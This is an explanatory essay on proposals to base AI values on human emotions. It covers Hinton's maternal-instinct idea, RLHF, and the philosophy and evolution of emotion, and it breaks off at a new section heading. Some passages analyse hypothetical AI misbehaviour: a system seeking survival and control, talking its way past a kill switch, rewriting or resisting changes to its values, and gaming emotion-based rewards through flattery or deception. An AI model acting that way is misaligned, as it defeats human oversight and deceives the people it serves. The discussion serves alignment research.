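# Human emotions as a guide to values for AI systems

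## What would it mean for an AI to take its values from human emotions?

Developers have to give goals to any AI system that acts on its own. The difficulty of matching those goals to what people want is called the alignment problem. Some researchers propose human emotions as the source of an AI's values. The AI would learn its values from the fear, anger, compassion and delight that people show, or it would have internal states that work like those emotions. The best-known version comes from Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. In August 2025, at the Ai4 industry conference in Las Vegas, he said that developers should build "maternal instincts" into AI.

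### Hinton's mother and baby

Hinton expects intelligent agents to adopt the goals of staying alive and getting more control, because these help with almost any task (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He does not think people can keep such agents submissive. In an interview with Zhao (2025), *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, he dismissed kill switches because a system that argues better than any human could talk the person at the switch out of using it. He therefore looked for a case in which a much less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, and the only one he knows is a baby and its mother.

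Hinton thinks the baby succeeds because evolution did a great deal to shape the mother. She cannot bear the sound of crying, her hormones reward her for being kind to the child, and she really does care about it. He grants that a superintelligent system could rewrite its own code to stop caring about people, but he thinks it would not want to, because it would foresee the harm to them. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) reports that he made this argument in October 2026 at Starmus, a science festival in Tenerife, using the example of a mother who longs to sleep while her child cries but does not wish to lose the instinct that wakes her. Hinton says this is true of most mothers, and he relies on other AI mothers to restrain any that go rogue.

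Hinton does not know how to build any of this. He conceded in Las Vegas that the technical route was unclear to him, Egan reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*. When asked in November 2025 whether work on the idea had begun, he answered "Not really" (quoted in Balogh, 2026, *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*). When he repeated the proposal in Toronto in 2026, he called it "the best I can do here, so far", according to the technology outlet BetaKit.

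The analogy also conflates the baby's cry, which is a human emotional response, with the mother's care, which is a state of the more intelligent party. A good mother does not obey every cry. She holds her child still for a vaccination while it screams, because she knows the vaccination is good for the child. An AI with perfect maternal care would still have to find out what is good for people and how reliably their emotions indicate it.

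### What others made of it

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that Hinton was offering a simplified version of his own "objective-driven AI". The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* explains that engineers would wire such a system so that it can act only towards given objectives and within guardrails. The guardrails include empathy and subservience to humans, along with many simple, lower-level rules such as not running people over. LeCun regards the whole set as the machine counterpart of animal drives. He seems to agree with Hinton less than he suggests, because Hinton's talk attacked the hope of keeping AI submissive, and LeCun still lists subservience as a guardrail. Engineers would also decide what their hand-written guardrails contain, regardless of what anyone else feels.

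Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who co-founded World Labs, told CNN that the framing was wrong and that AI should preserve human dignity and agency. That is hard to reconcile with a future in which people are in the position of babies. Egan also reports that Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI, would rather build collaborative relationships between people and AI than try to instil human values in it.

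Other critics questioned the biology. Harrison Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, points out that many women feel no immediate bond with a newborn and that attachment often takes time to learn. She draws on the journalist Chelsea Conaboy, who regards the maternal instinct as a story that men constructed and called science. When Conaboy made that argument in 2022, the blog post *Another dismissal of biological facts that go against ideology* (2022), on Why Evolution Is True, attacked it and recommended the anthropologist Sarah Hrdy instead. But Hrdy's work also poses a problem for Hinton. A review of it in The New York Review of Books describes ancestral mothers who loved their children and also had "needs and priorities" of their own.

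That last point is a bigger problem for Hinton than the dispute over whether the instinct exists. His argument doesn't depend on women in particular, since a devoted father or grandparent would serve as well. This also partly answers Boran's (2026) complaint, in *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, that the metaphor treats care as feminine and self-sacrifice as natural for women. But his argument does require unconditional care, which he told Zhao mothers provide. If human mothers weigh a child against other things they want, an AI that faithfully copied their care would weigh humanity against other things it wanted.

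### Emotion, affect, appraisal, judgement and value

Appraisal, emotion and affect are distinct. Suppose a man on a crowded train sees a teenager shove past a woman with a walking stick. Before he has thought about it, he interprets the scene as a strong person hurting a frail one for no good reason. That evaluation is an appraisal. It triggers anger, an emotion that is directed at the teenager and feels bad. That bad feeling is the anger's affect. Affect is broader than emotion, because a person can feel low or cheerful without being angry or pleased at anything.

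The man also thinks "that was wrong". This is a moral judgement, and because it came to him immediately and without reasoning, psychologists would call it a moral intuition. Finally, he values the considerate treatment of frail people. He valued it before he was angry and will still value it after the anger fades.

Suppose he then notices that the teenager was lunging to catch a falling toddler. His appraisal was mistaken, and philosophers would say that his anger was not fitting, because it presented its object as having a property that the object lacked. The mistake does not undermine the value behind his anger. An AI that recorded only his scowl would have learned that he was angry, but also something false about the teenager.

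Theorists disagree about how clearly emotions divide into distinct types. The neuroscientist Lisa Feldman Barrett argues that emotions are learned concepts, shaped by the society in which a person grows up, according to an article published by the Association for Psychological Science. If she is right, an AI that learns from emotions learns partly from a culture. Some accounts also tie values much more closely to feeling than the train example does. The AI researcher Kaj Sotala, for instance, treats human values as mental representations that carry an affective charge.

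### How training turns approval into behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a score for the results, and shifts towards the actions that scored well. The reward function is the rule that assigns the scores. Balogh's small example is a simulated world in which a "child" network can bring people water or continue its own task. Bringing clean water to the right person earns a token of thanks worth 3 points.

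Such a system usually also learns a value function, which estimates how much reward it can expect from its current state. In Balogh's world each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.95, so the prospect of being thanked one step from now is worth 2.85 points, ignoring any later rewards. The name can be confusing, because a value function forecasts reward regardless of what the reward is for, while a person's values are the things that matter to them. A system can forecast its reward very well even if its reward function is one that nobody should want.

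Nobody knows how to write a reward function for a kind or helpful answer, so developers of language models derive one from people's choices, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model produces two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict many such choices. It gives each answer a score, and the gap between two scores determines the predicted probability that a person would prefer the higher-scoring answer. In the usual formula, a gap of one point means a 73% chance, and a gap of three points means about 95%. The reward model then serves as the reward function, and developers train the language model to score well on it.

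Emotions can influence a rater's choice between answers. They may prefer an answer because it is correct, because it is flattering, or because the other one was slightly embarrassing to read. The reward model is trained on the choice but not the reason for it. A star rating or a smile at a camera would also count as human evaluation, and the smile is much closer to raw feeling.

### Predicting emotions, being rewarded for them, and having them

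Proposals to base AI on human emotions differ in how the system uses those emotions. The forum post *Sentience-Based Alignment Strategies* collects a wide range of examples.

A system may simply predict human responses. Delphi, a model from the Allen Institute, was trained on millions of human moral judgements, which are closely related to emotions, and agreed with people on about 92% of test cases. However, a system can predict how people will feel without having any motive to treat them well, as a con artist does.

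A system may instead be rewarded for how people respond to it. The post mentions robots that learned through reinforcement learning to read faces and respond with comforting actions. If a pleased face is itself the reward, training strengthens any behavior that produces one. That includes comforting people, but also sycophancy, which is telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

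Hinton goes further and wants an AI to have states that function as emotions do. A person's distress would trigger a state in the machine that lastingly changes its priorities. Research on self-other overlap, which trains agents to represent other minds much as they represent themselves, is a step in this direction. The philosopher Paul Thagard, whom Boran cites, objects that maternal care depends on chemistry and physiology that computers lack. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus denies that language models are beings at all and calls them "interactive fiction", in a rebuttal that Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*. Both objections count against the claim that an AI would feel anything, but they have less force against a state that only functions as care does. The more relevant worry about such a state, raised in Boran's column,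 is that simulated caring may not last once incentives change.

Balogh has built a small model of such a state. The child network learns to score each action from 0 to 1 for its effect on the person in need. If any action scores at least one half, the network may choose only among those that do, even if another would bring more reward. Balogh proves that multiplying the reward by a care factor would not suffice, because a large enough reward would outweigh it. Networks with this restriction caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes. The guarantee holds for a tiny world with a correct model of consequences, and only while the restriction and the rule for updating the network stay protected. Balogh leaves open whether the child would choose to keep the mechanism, which is Hinton's central claim. Balogh also defined harm by hand instead of having the network learn it from anyone's emotions.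 Poisoning someone scores 0, leaving them thirsty past the deadline scores 0.2, and relief scores 1.

### Reliable about what?

If a man is terrified of a house spider, a camera that detects his fear has correctly detected what he feels, even though the spider is harmless.

The man's fear of the spider is a poor guide to what he would endorse on reflection, meaning what he would still approve of after learning the relevant facts and thinking them over. He may know that the spider cannot hurt him. If asked when he is calm, he might say that he would like to be rid of the fear and that he does not want his home full of insecticide.

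The fear is also a poor guide to what is morally right. It presents the spider as a threat, but the spider is harmless, so the fear gives no reason to kill it. If spiders matter morally even slightly, the fear favors the wrong action.

A household robot that treated a man's fear of spiders as evidence of his feelings would learn something true about him. A robot rewarded for reducing that fear might spray every room each week, or hide the spiders' nest from him, since that would reduce his fear just as well. A high accuracy score therefore needs careful interpretation, because Delphi's 92% measures agreement with the judgements people gave. It doesn't show whether those people would stand by their judgements or whether the judgements were right.

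Reflective endorsement also does not guarantee moral rightness, because a person may think carefully and still care about something vile. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) gives the example of drug cartels, whose members care about their operation as truly as the staff of Médecins Sans Frontières care about theirs. People also reach conflicting answers when they reflect. Hinton told Zhao that asking an AI to align with human values is like asking for a line parallel to two lines at right angles. He meant this as a criticism of alignment research, but it also applies to his own proposal if the AI mother has more than one child.

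### The argument in four premises

The case for emotions as a source of an AI's values needs all of the following:

1. Emotions carry information about value.
2. The origins of emotions, in evolution and in individual learning, make that information sound.
3. Training can extract the information from what people say, choose and show.
4. The information stays sound when a capable system optimises for it.

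The spider example is consistent with the first premise, since a smoke alarm that sometimes goes off for toast still carries information about fires. But the example shows that the premise needs a standard. Almost nobody denies that emotions reveal what people feel, and the dispute is over the other two standards.

Hinton himself supplies evidence against trusting an emotion because evolution produced it. Lichtenberg reports that Hinton said in New York in 2026 that competition between warring bands had left humans tribal and "extremely nasty to the other tribe". Evolution produced this nastiness as well as the mother's tenderness. Someone who trusts the tenderness because it evolved has to explain why the nastiness doesn't deserve the same trust, and any explanation will have to draw on something besides evolution.

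The third premise is partly a question of engineering, but engineering alone cannot settle it. The scowl on the train could have been a response to a real wrong or to a rescue mistaken for one, and more pictures of scowls would not show which. Settling the premise also requires a standard for which reactions count as evidence of value and which count as errors.

The fourth becomes more of a problem as the system becomes more capable. A weak system that aims at calm faces will mostly do calming things, because it can do little else. A strong one can find other ways to produce calm faces, such as the hidden nest, the flattering lie and perhaps the sedative. A system with emotion-like states of its own faces a different version of the problem. *Sentience-Based Alignment Strategies* warns that an AI capable of reflection might come to regard its programmed compassion as an arbitrary leftover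 of training. Hinton's reply is that a caring system would not want to lose its care. At most, this explains why the system would resist having its care deliberately removed, not whether it cared about the right things to begin with.

The argument needs all four premises, so someone who gave each an 80% chance of being true, and treated them as independent, would give the whole argument only about a 41% chance. More modest uses of emotion can still be justified if a premise is false. If only the fourth is false, for example, an AI could still consult human feelings as one source of evidence, provided that nobody trains it to produce those feelings.

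## Do evolved emotions tell us what is valuable?

According to the perceptual theory of emotion, emotions carry information about value because they are a way of perceiving it. For example, a woman sees a brown dog and is afraid of it, and in her fear the dog seems dangerous. On this view, her fear gives her a reason to believe that the dog is dangerous, much as her eyesight gives her a reason to believe that it is brown.

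*Are emotions perceptions of value (and why this matters)?* (Kurth, Crosby and Basse, 2018) sets out the philosopher Christine Tappolet's version of the view that emotions are perceptions of value. On her account, someone who feels disgust at maggot-infested meat literally perceives the meat as disgusting. *Taking the Perceptual Analogy Seriously* (Milona, 2016) quotes a moral example from Sabine Döring, who also defends the view. A person watches a caretaker punish a toddler harshly and feels indignant. While she is indignant, the punishment seems unjust to her, just as it seems to her that a cat is on the mat when she sees one there.

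Tappolet's main evidence is that emotions have much in common with sense perceptions. Both are conscious, and each has its own feel. People can't decide to fear a dog, just as they can't decide to see the sky as blue. Things in the world usually cause both, and both can be mistaken, as when people laugh at something that isn't funny. Both are slow to change when a person's beliefs change.

Tappolet's *Value and emotions* explains how the perceptual theory avoids the main problems of two older theories. William James identified emotions with bodily sensations such as a racing heart. But a racing heart isn't about anything, whereas people are afraid of a dog or angry with a neighbour, and their fear can be mistaken, as when they fear a harmless spider. Other philosophers identify emotions with judgements, so that to fear a dog is to judge it fearsome. They struggle to explain how a baby with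 no concept of fearsomeness can be afraid. A perception can be about something without requiring concepts, as when a baby sees a shape that it couldn't describe.

An emotion provides a defeasible reason, meaning one that further information can cancel. If the woman notices that the street lamp gives off an orange light, she loses her reason to think the dog is brown. Similarly, she loses her reason to think it dangerous if she notices that it is old, toothless and on a short chain. Until then, according to Mitchell's *The Epistemology of Emotional Experience*, a perceptualist can say that the woman needs no argument to get from her fear to the belief that the dog is dangerous.

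Someone who wants an AI to learn from emotions needs only a modest claim, such as the claim that fear is some evidence of danger. Many perceptualists claim much more. Milona defends the view that all substantive knowledge of good and bad rests ultimately on emotion, as all knowledge of the physical world rests on the senses. He exempts conceptual truths, for example that two situations cannot differ in value unless they also differ in some other way. If he is right, developers who want to keep human feeling out of an AI's values have no other source for those values.

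Emotions, unlike eyesight, depend on other mental states. Milona and Naar discuss this objection to the perceptual theory of emotion, raised by Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni, in *Sentimental Perceptualism and the Challenge from Cognitive Bases*. A person can see the redness of a tomato without any earlier awareness of the tomato, but she cannot fear a dog unless she already sees it, hears it, remembers it or believes it is there. Her fear therefore inherits any mistakes in those other states, just as the man on the train was angry because he had misread the teenager's shove. Milona and Naar think the perceptual theory can be defended against the objection, but only by accepting several controversial claims. An observer who wants to know what a person's fear is evidence of must also find out what she thinks is in front of her.

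### Emotions that persist against better judgement

Some people are terrified on every flight even though they know how safe flying is. Philosophers call an emotion recalcitrant when it persists although the person judges it unjustified. The standard example, from Hume, is someone who still fears falling though she knows she is safe.

Perceptualists regard recalcitrance as evidence for their theory. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length have arrowheads pointing in opposite directions, and one line still looks longer after the viewer has measured both. A climber's fear may similarly persist after she has checked her harness. If fear were a judgement, she would be judging both that she is in danger and that she isn't. Mitchell notes that her state seems much less confused than that.

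But nobody is irrational for seeing one line as longer in an optical illusion, while a lasting terror of flying does seem at least slightly irrational. Kurth and colleagues report Tappolet's reply that emotions are more malleable than the senses. Effort won't make the two lines look equal, but people do overcome a fear of flying, so it makes sense to criticise them for keeping it. Benbaji, in *How is recalcitrant emotion possible?*, rejects the comparison with illusions and thinks it has misled philosophers about what recalcitrant emotions are.

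Tappolet's reply explains the criticism well enough, but it raises another problem. If people can unlearn a bad fear, they can also learn one from a frightening film or an anxious parent. Emotions that a person's surroundings can change are harder to trust than emotions with fixed, well-known errors would be.

Recalcitrant emotions aren't always mistaken, either. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn judges that he ought to hand over his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but he can't do it. His sympathy rightly overrode the judgement his society had taught him. András Szigeti, a critic of the perceptual theory, accepts this example in *No Need to Get Emotional?* (2013). An AI that always sided with people's considered opinions against their feelings would have supported handing Jim over.

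### Can fear justify itself?

Mitchell reports two of Michael Brady's objections. If someone asks "Why do you see that as a tree?", the only sensible answer is an explanation of how eyes and brains work. "Why are you afraid of that dog?" is a request for reasons, such as the dog's teeth or its growl. But these are already reasons to believe that the dog is dangerous, so it isn't clear what the fear adds.

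Brady's other objection depends on a common philosophical view of value words, that to call a dog dangerous is partly to say that fear is a fitting response to it. On that view, if a man's fear gave him a reason to think the dog dangerous, it would also give him a reason to think his fear was fitting. Brady finds this absurd, because the mere fact that someone is afraid can't show that he ought to be.

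Mitchell answers the first objection, that emotions always need further reasons, with the example of a woman crying at the funeral of a close relative. Nobody asks why she is sad about the death, and the question would be out of place because her grief is so plainly justified. One such case is enough to refute the objection. Mitchell concedes that for most emotions it does make sense to ask why, because the person's own concerns are part of the experience. Someone who fears a dog is aware of the dog and also of herself as threatened, and every emotion includes some approval or disapproval of its object. An emotion can therefore go wrong in more ways than the sight of a tree can. Mitchell's example is also limited. The woman's grief is excellent evidence that this death is a loss for her, but that is a fact about what matters to one person.

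The objection that an emotion cannot justify itself has less force for an outside observer. A sailor can rely on a barometer if he knows that its readings usually match the weather. Similarly, someone who knows that a woman's fears usually match real dangers can treat her fear of a dog as evidence that it is dangerous, even before he learns anything about its teeth. But he needs evidence of her reliability other than the fear itself.

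Brady doubts that emotions are reliable enough to tell us what is valuable. Fear tends to start on slight evidence, because a creature that waits for proof of a predator may be killed first. He thinks the same is true of emotions that people acquire through their upbringing, such as shame and pride. In his view, emotions are useful because they hold a person's attention on something that may matter, which prompts her to look for reasons. Someone who fears a dog, for example, may ask whether it is dangerous, but she needs reasoning to answer that.

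Milona replies with the case of a hiker who sees what looks like a shallow stream in the distance. As she gets closer, she realises it is sunlight shimmering on dry stone. Her first impression also rested on slight evidence, and she corrected it by looking again. Fear usually fades in the same way when the rustling in the bushes turns out to be the wind, and anger at someone for stepping on your toe fades when it turns out that they stumbled. Milona therefore compares emotions to guard dogs, which calm down when they learn more, rather than to alarm bells. He also doubts that emotions naturally lead to reflection, since angry people tend to retaliate and animals feel fear without asking whether it is accurate.

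The guard-dog comparison depends on the empirical claim that emotional responses tend to become more accurate as people learn more of the facts. Milona supports this claim with examples, not measurements. If the claim is true, an AI should give much more weight to the reactions of people who know a situation well than to those of people who have just heard of it.

### Emotions as mental shortcuts

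Szigeti thinks emotions go wrong because they are heuristics, mental shortcuts that replace a hard question with an easier one. People often judge how dangerous flying is by how easily they can recall a plane crash, and they decide how severely to punish someone by how outraged they feel. They also judge risks by dread instead of estimating them. Szigeti cites research by Paul Slovic and colleagues, who found that people see activities linked to cancer as riskier, and more in need of regulation, than activities linked to less dreaded harms such as accidents.

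Szigeti grants that these shortcuts usually work in familiar surroundings and sometimes beat careful reasoning, but he denies that emotions are the final authority on value. A shortcut answers a substitute question, so it fails wherever the real question has a different answer. Those failures are systematic, so collecting reactions from more people would not average them out, because everyone's reactions would be wrong in the same direction.

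Guilt, for example, responds most strongly to a single visible act in which one person harms one or a few others. People who pollute along with millions of others tend to feel little or no guilt. Yet moral philosophers of quite different schools agree that contributing to a collective harm can be as bad as doing harm alone. An AI that judged wrongdoing by guilt would see little wrong with contributing to pollution.

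Szigeti also discusses Sophie, a mother whose Nazi captors will kill both her children unless she chooses one to save. After choosing, she feels something like guilt, although she may believe she did nothing wrong. Neither she nor anyone else can tell whether the feeling is guilt or regret. Szigeti argues that she cannot use the feeling as evidence if she does not know which it is.

A perceptualist might restrict the claim to normal people in normal conditions. Szigeti answers that a straight stick in water looks bent to normal people in normal conditions. He also cites an experiment by Daniel Bartels and David Pizarro on dilemmas in which killing one person would save several. Participants who favoured the killing, as utilitarians do, tended to score higher on traits such as callousness. If normal feeling settled moral questions, this correlation would be evidence against utilitarianism.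 Utilitarianism may well be false, but the personalities of people who agree with it don't show that.

Milona answers all these cases by comparing emotion with eyesight. Visual illusions also persist after people have recognised them, and nobody infers that some faculty other than the senses is the final authority on the physical world. Other perceptions correct the mistaken one. Milona thinks other emotions correct a mistaken emotion in the same way. In his example, a man strolling down a bike path gets angry when a cyclist shouts at him to move. The man then drops his anger because he accepts that it is good to look out for other people's safety, as the cyclist was doing. Milona thinks the man holds this principle because of many earlier emotional experiences. People also learn to discount their emotions when they are drunk or facing criticism, and to trust someone else's judgement over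 their own.

On pollution, Milona points out that people learned about protons by using their senses, even though nobody can see one. Likewise, a person may learn directly from her emotions only about her own welfare and that of the people she cares about. If the idea of morality includes a demand for unselfish concern for human welfare, as Philippa Foot held, she can then work out that polluting is wrong without feeling guilty about it. Milona compares Sophie's case to peering at a large shape through fog. He thinks the theory handles this case well because it predicts that the hardest moral questions will be the ones on which people's emotions are hardest to read.

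Milona's defence succeeds against the claim that people must have some source of moral knowledge other than emotion, though he admits that he has only begun to explain how people combine their emotions with other knowledge. But the defence requires him to move authority from single emotions to a lifetime of past emotions, the principles that people have drawn from them, and the advice of people they trust. The man on the bike path was wrong while he was angry, and a system that recorded his anger would have recorded a reaction that he was about to reject because of his principles. Milona and Szigeti disagree about where the correction comes from, but neither would recommend relying on uncorrected reactions. Hume and Adam Smith both proposed methods of correcting them.

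### Fitting emotions that are wrong to feel

An emotion may be accurate and still be wrong to feel. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson argued in 2000 that philosophers confuse two senses in which an emotion can be appropriate. As Yao explains, it can be fitting, meaning that it represents its object accurately, or it can be morally proper to feel. D'Arms and Jacobson call it the moralistic fallacy to conclude that an emotion doesn't fit simply because it is wrong to feel.

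A review of *Rational Sentimentalism* gives the example of a sexist joke. If the joke is funny, amusement fits it, though there may still be moral reasons not to be amused. Similarly, envy fits when a rival has something good that one lacks, even if a decent person would not feel it. There can also be moral reasons to feel an emotion that doesn't fit. It may be kind to be amused by a nervous friend's feeble joke, but this doesn't make the joke funnier.

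Tappolet addresses a related problem with the view, accepted by many philosophers, that something is admirable if and only if admiration is appropriate towards it. If a dictator imprisons everyone who fails to admire him, his subjects have an excellent reason to admire him, but he is no more admirable than before. Tappolet responds by defining an appropriate emotion as an accurate one. This comes close to saying that a thing is admirable when it is admirable, and she accepts this circularity. She thinks the definition is still informative, because people who wonder whether a thing is admirable have nothing more basic to consult than their admiration.

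Not everyone agrees that moral considerations are so separate from fit. A joke that relies on a false and demeaning stereotype may be less funny for that reason. But D'Arms and Jacobson's warning still applies to an AI that learns from laughter. Even if the perceptual theory is entirely correct, laughter would be evidence that a joke was funny, not that telling it was right. Fear, disgust and envy would likewise be evidence of what is dangerous, disgusting or enviable, and the AI would still have to learn how much each of these matters morally.

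### What natural selection rewards

People have good reason to trust their eyes about the edge of a cliff, because ancestors who misjudged it left fewer descendants. A similar explanation for emotions would have to show that natural selection favoured accuracy about value. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, provide a precise way to think about what it did favour. They asked where the reward function of a learning animal comes from, and defined the optimal reward function as the one that maximises expected fitness over a distribution of environments:

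$$r^* = \arg\max_{r} \; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P}\big[\,F(\text{life of an agent with reward } r \text{ in environment } E)\,\big]$$

Here P gives the probability of each environment E the agent might face, and F is the fitness function, which scores the agent's whole life. For an animal, F would measure reproductive success. The agent never observes F. It is born with a reward function r and learns during its life to get as much of that reward as it can. Evolution, or an engineer who imitates it, selects among many candidates for r and keeps the ones whose agents had the highest fitness.

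In one simulation, an agent lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It gains fitness only while it isn't hungry, but it cannot eat when it is thirsty. The best reward functions also rewarded the agent for not being thirsty, although thirst itself does not count towards fitness. This extra reward helps the agent find its way to the food when its ability to learn is limited. Pleasant and unpleasant feelings in animals plausibly work the same way. They make an animal care about things that helped its ancestors reproduce, whether or not it cares about having descendants.

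Such a reward function can be optimal and still be a poor guide to value, partly because selection minimises fitness losses rather than the number of errors. Suppose an animal loses 1 unit of fitness by running from a rustle in the grass, and 100 by staying put when the rustle is a predator. Running is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a predator is above 1%. If the animal's fear started at exactly that threshold, 99 out of 100 rustles at the threshold would be false alarms. A perceptualist could answer that a 1% chance of being eaten is real danger, so the fear is fitting every time. That is a fair answer, but it means that we can learn very little from a frightened face about how likely the harm is.

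Another reason is that the definition averages over past environments. A craving for sugar helped people when ripe fruit was the sweetest food available, but it serves them badly in a supermarket. The psychologist Joshua Greene argues that emotions are least trustworthy on problems that are unfamiliar in this way.

Even if the environment had never changed, fitness would still differ from value. Sexual jealousy can raise the number of a man's descendants while making him and his partner miserable. Hostility towards the neighbouring band, which Hinton blames on our evolutionary past, could win land and food for the attackers' children. In both cases selection worked properly and produced emotions that maximise fitness, but hardly anyone thinks on reflection that fitness is what matters.

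Fitness and a person's good largely overlap. Broken bones, poisoned food and the death of a child are bad for both. Evolution therefore gives some reason to trust fear of heights and a parent's alarm at a child's cough, but much less reason to trust the emotions that drive people to compete with one another.

### The case of incest

Sibling incest is a good test case because psychologists know a lot about how the aversion to it develops. Children of close relatives are more likely to inherit two copies of a harmful gene, so an aversion to sex with siblings raises fitness. But people can't see genes, and in 1891 the Finnish anthropologist Edvard Westermarck proposed that they become averse to sex with those they grew up with.

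Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2003) tested this idea on moral judgements in *Does morality have a biological basis?* People are unlikely to say frankly whether they are attracted to a sibling, so the researchers asked participants how wrong sibling incest was when other people committed it. They compared the answers with how long each participant had lived with a sibling of the opposite sex during childhood. Those who had lived together for longer condemned incest more strongly. This was true even when the researchers controlled for genetic relatedness, and also among participants who had grown up with unrelated children such as step-siblings. Participants' beliefs about their relatedness made no difference once the researchers accounted for the years of living together.

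This mechanism identifies siblings well, since children who share a home for years usually are siblings. But the participants were judging strangers, and how long a man lived with his stepsister has no bearing on whether two other people acted wrongly. The study is also correlational. It explains only differences in how strongly people condemn incest, not why they condemn it at all, since many people who grew up without siblings condemn it too.

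Jonathan Haidt made the bolder claim that people often have no reasons for condemning incest. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), he describes a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, who decide to have sex. She is on the pill and he uses a condom. They enjoy it, decide not to do it again, keep it secret and feel closer to each other. Most people say immediately that it was wrong. They mention inbreeding and emotional damage, then remember that the siblings used contraception and weren't hurt. Many end up saying that they can't explain it but just know that it is wrong, which Haidt calls moral dumbfounding. Szigeti cites this as evidence that revulsion can outweigh even a person's best judgement.

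Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark*, challenged this reading. They found that participants tended not to believe that the siblings' actions were harmless, despite what they were told in the story. Expecting harm is an ordinary reason to disapprove, and people still have that reason even if an interviewer refuses to accept it. Some participants also thought that an act can be wrong because it violates a norm, even if nobody suffers. When the researchers took such reasons into account, hardly anyone was still dumbfounded. Even someone who believed the happy ending could object that Julie and Mark couldn't have known how it would turn out, just as a drunk driver does something wrong even if he gets home without hitting anyone.

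Royzman's team makes it hard to argue that people condemn Julie and Mark for no reason, but it is less clear that those reasons cause the condemnation. People can sincerely accept a reason that had little to do with how they reached their verdict. The findings on childhood homes suggest that the strength of the verdict depends partly on something they would not think to mention. An AI that asked people for their reasons would learn what they believe about incest, but it might not learn why they feel so strongly about it.

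### Debunking and its limits

Arguments that attack a belief by explaining where it came from are known as debunking arguments. Guy Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives their general form:

1. A certain process explains why a person holds a belief. (The causal premise.)
2. That process does not track the truth about the subject of the belief. (The epistemic premise.)
3. Therefore the person's belief is not justified.

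A man who believes that it is raining in Lima because a coin came up heads has no justification for his belief, even if it is raining, since the coin toss has no connection to the weather. The argument about incest works similarly. Its causal premise is that childhood living arrangements partly explain how strongly people condemn incest, and its epistemic premise is that those arrangements have nothing to do with how wrong a stranger's act is. The argument discredits only the part of the condemnation's strength that those arrangements explain. It doesn't undermine the objection that incest often involves the abuse of a younger relative.

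Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) extends the argument to evaluative beliefs in general. She aims it at realists, who hold that some things are valuable independently of anyone's attitudes. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value, including their own survival, their children and those who return favours. Street asks realists how this influence relates to the independent truths they believe in.

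If natural selection shaped human values in ways that had nothing to do with the truth about what is valuable, only an extraordinary coincidence would have brought them close to it. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the boat's course.

Street thinks it is a poor scientific hypothesis that our emotions track value because ancestors who grasped the truth about value had more descendants. Parents who feel strongly that they should feed their children will have more grandchildren whether or not the feeling is correct, so its correctness isn't needed to explain why it spread. This challenges the perceptual theory, which compares emotions to senses such as sight. Any explanation of why seeing tigers helped our ancestors survive has to mention tigers, but Street can explain why loving their children helped them reproduce without assuming that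 children are valuable.

Realists usually reply by proposing a third factor that connects selection with the truth about value. David Enoch (2010), in *The Epistemological Challenge to Metanormative Realism*, suggests that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection favoured creatures that aimed at survival and were therefore inclined to believe that it is good. On this account, their belief is true, and not by coincidence, even though its truth did not cause them to hold it. Street objects that this reply assumes a truth about value, when the question was whether people can know any such truth. Realists can answer that nobody can check eyesight without relying on the senses at some point. Milona makes a similar point about how people know when their emotions are reliable.

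If the realist reply succeeds, it supports trusting emotions only to the extent that the things selection favoured are good. Selection may have favoured both tenderness towards one's children and hatred of the neighbouring band, so we still need a reason to trust the first and not the second.

Street herself rejects the idea that value is independent of attitudes. On her view, what is valuable for a person depends on what follows from that person's own attitudes, given the facts. Evolution provided the attitudes people start from, and there was no separate truth for them to miss. People can still make mistakes. For example, a man's terror of a house spider is a mistake if it conflicts with everything else he believes and wants. But a torturer whose attitudes all fit together makes no mistake, which most people find hard to accept. For an AI, this view would remove the gap between what people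 would endorse on reflection and what is morally right. It would also allow different people to have different correct values.

Other philosophers want to debunk intuitive reactions but not conclusions reached by reasoning. In *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), Peter Singer argues this way for the principle that it is better to save five lives than one. Kahane objects that such a principle depends on beliefs, such as that death and suffering are bad, and that natural selection explains these beliefs at least as easily as it explains disgust at incest. Reasoning can reveal that two of a person's values conflict, but it has to start from some values. If an evolutionary origin discredits the disgust, it also discredits those starting values.

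De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The Objectivity of Ethics and the Unity of Practical Reason*, reply that evolution leaves one principle intact, that everyone's good counts equally. Natural selection can hardly explain that belief, because creatures that cared as much about strangers as about their own children would have left fewer descendants. De Lazari-Radek and Singer may be right, but the principle only covers how to weigh one person's good against another's. Anyone applying it must still decide what is good for a person, and will probably begin with the thought that pain is bad. This includes a developer who distrusts human emotions and writes an AI's principles by hand.

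## Can emotions learn well enough to be trusted in new situations?

Natural selection shaped human emotions, but a person's emotions also change with experience. A child who touches a hot stove learns to fear it, and a new employee learns to sense what will offend her colleagues. If this learning works well enough, it might correct some of the errors that evolution left in our emotions and help them guide us in situations that none of our ancestors faced. The philosopher Peter Railton is optimistic about this, but the psychologist Joshua Greene, who distrusts emotions on unfamiliar problems, is much less so. Much of their debate concerns two imaginary accidents.

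### The switch and the footbridge

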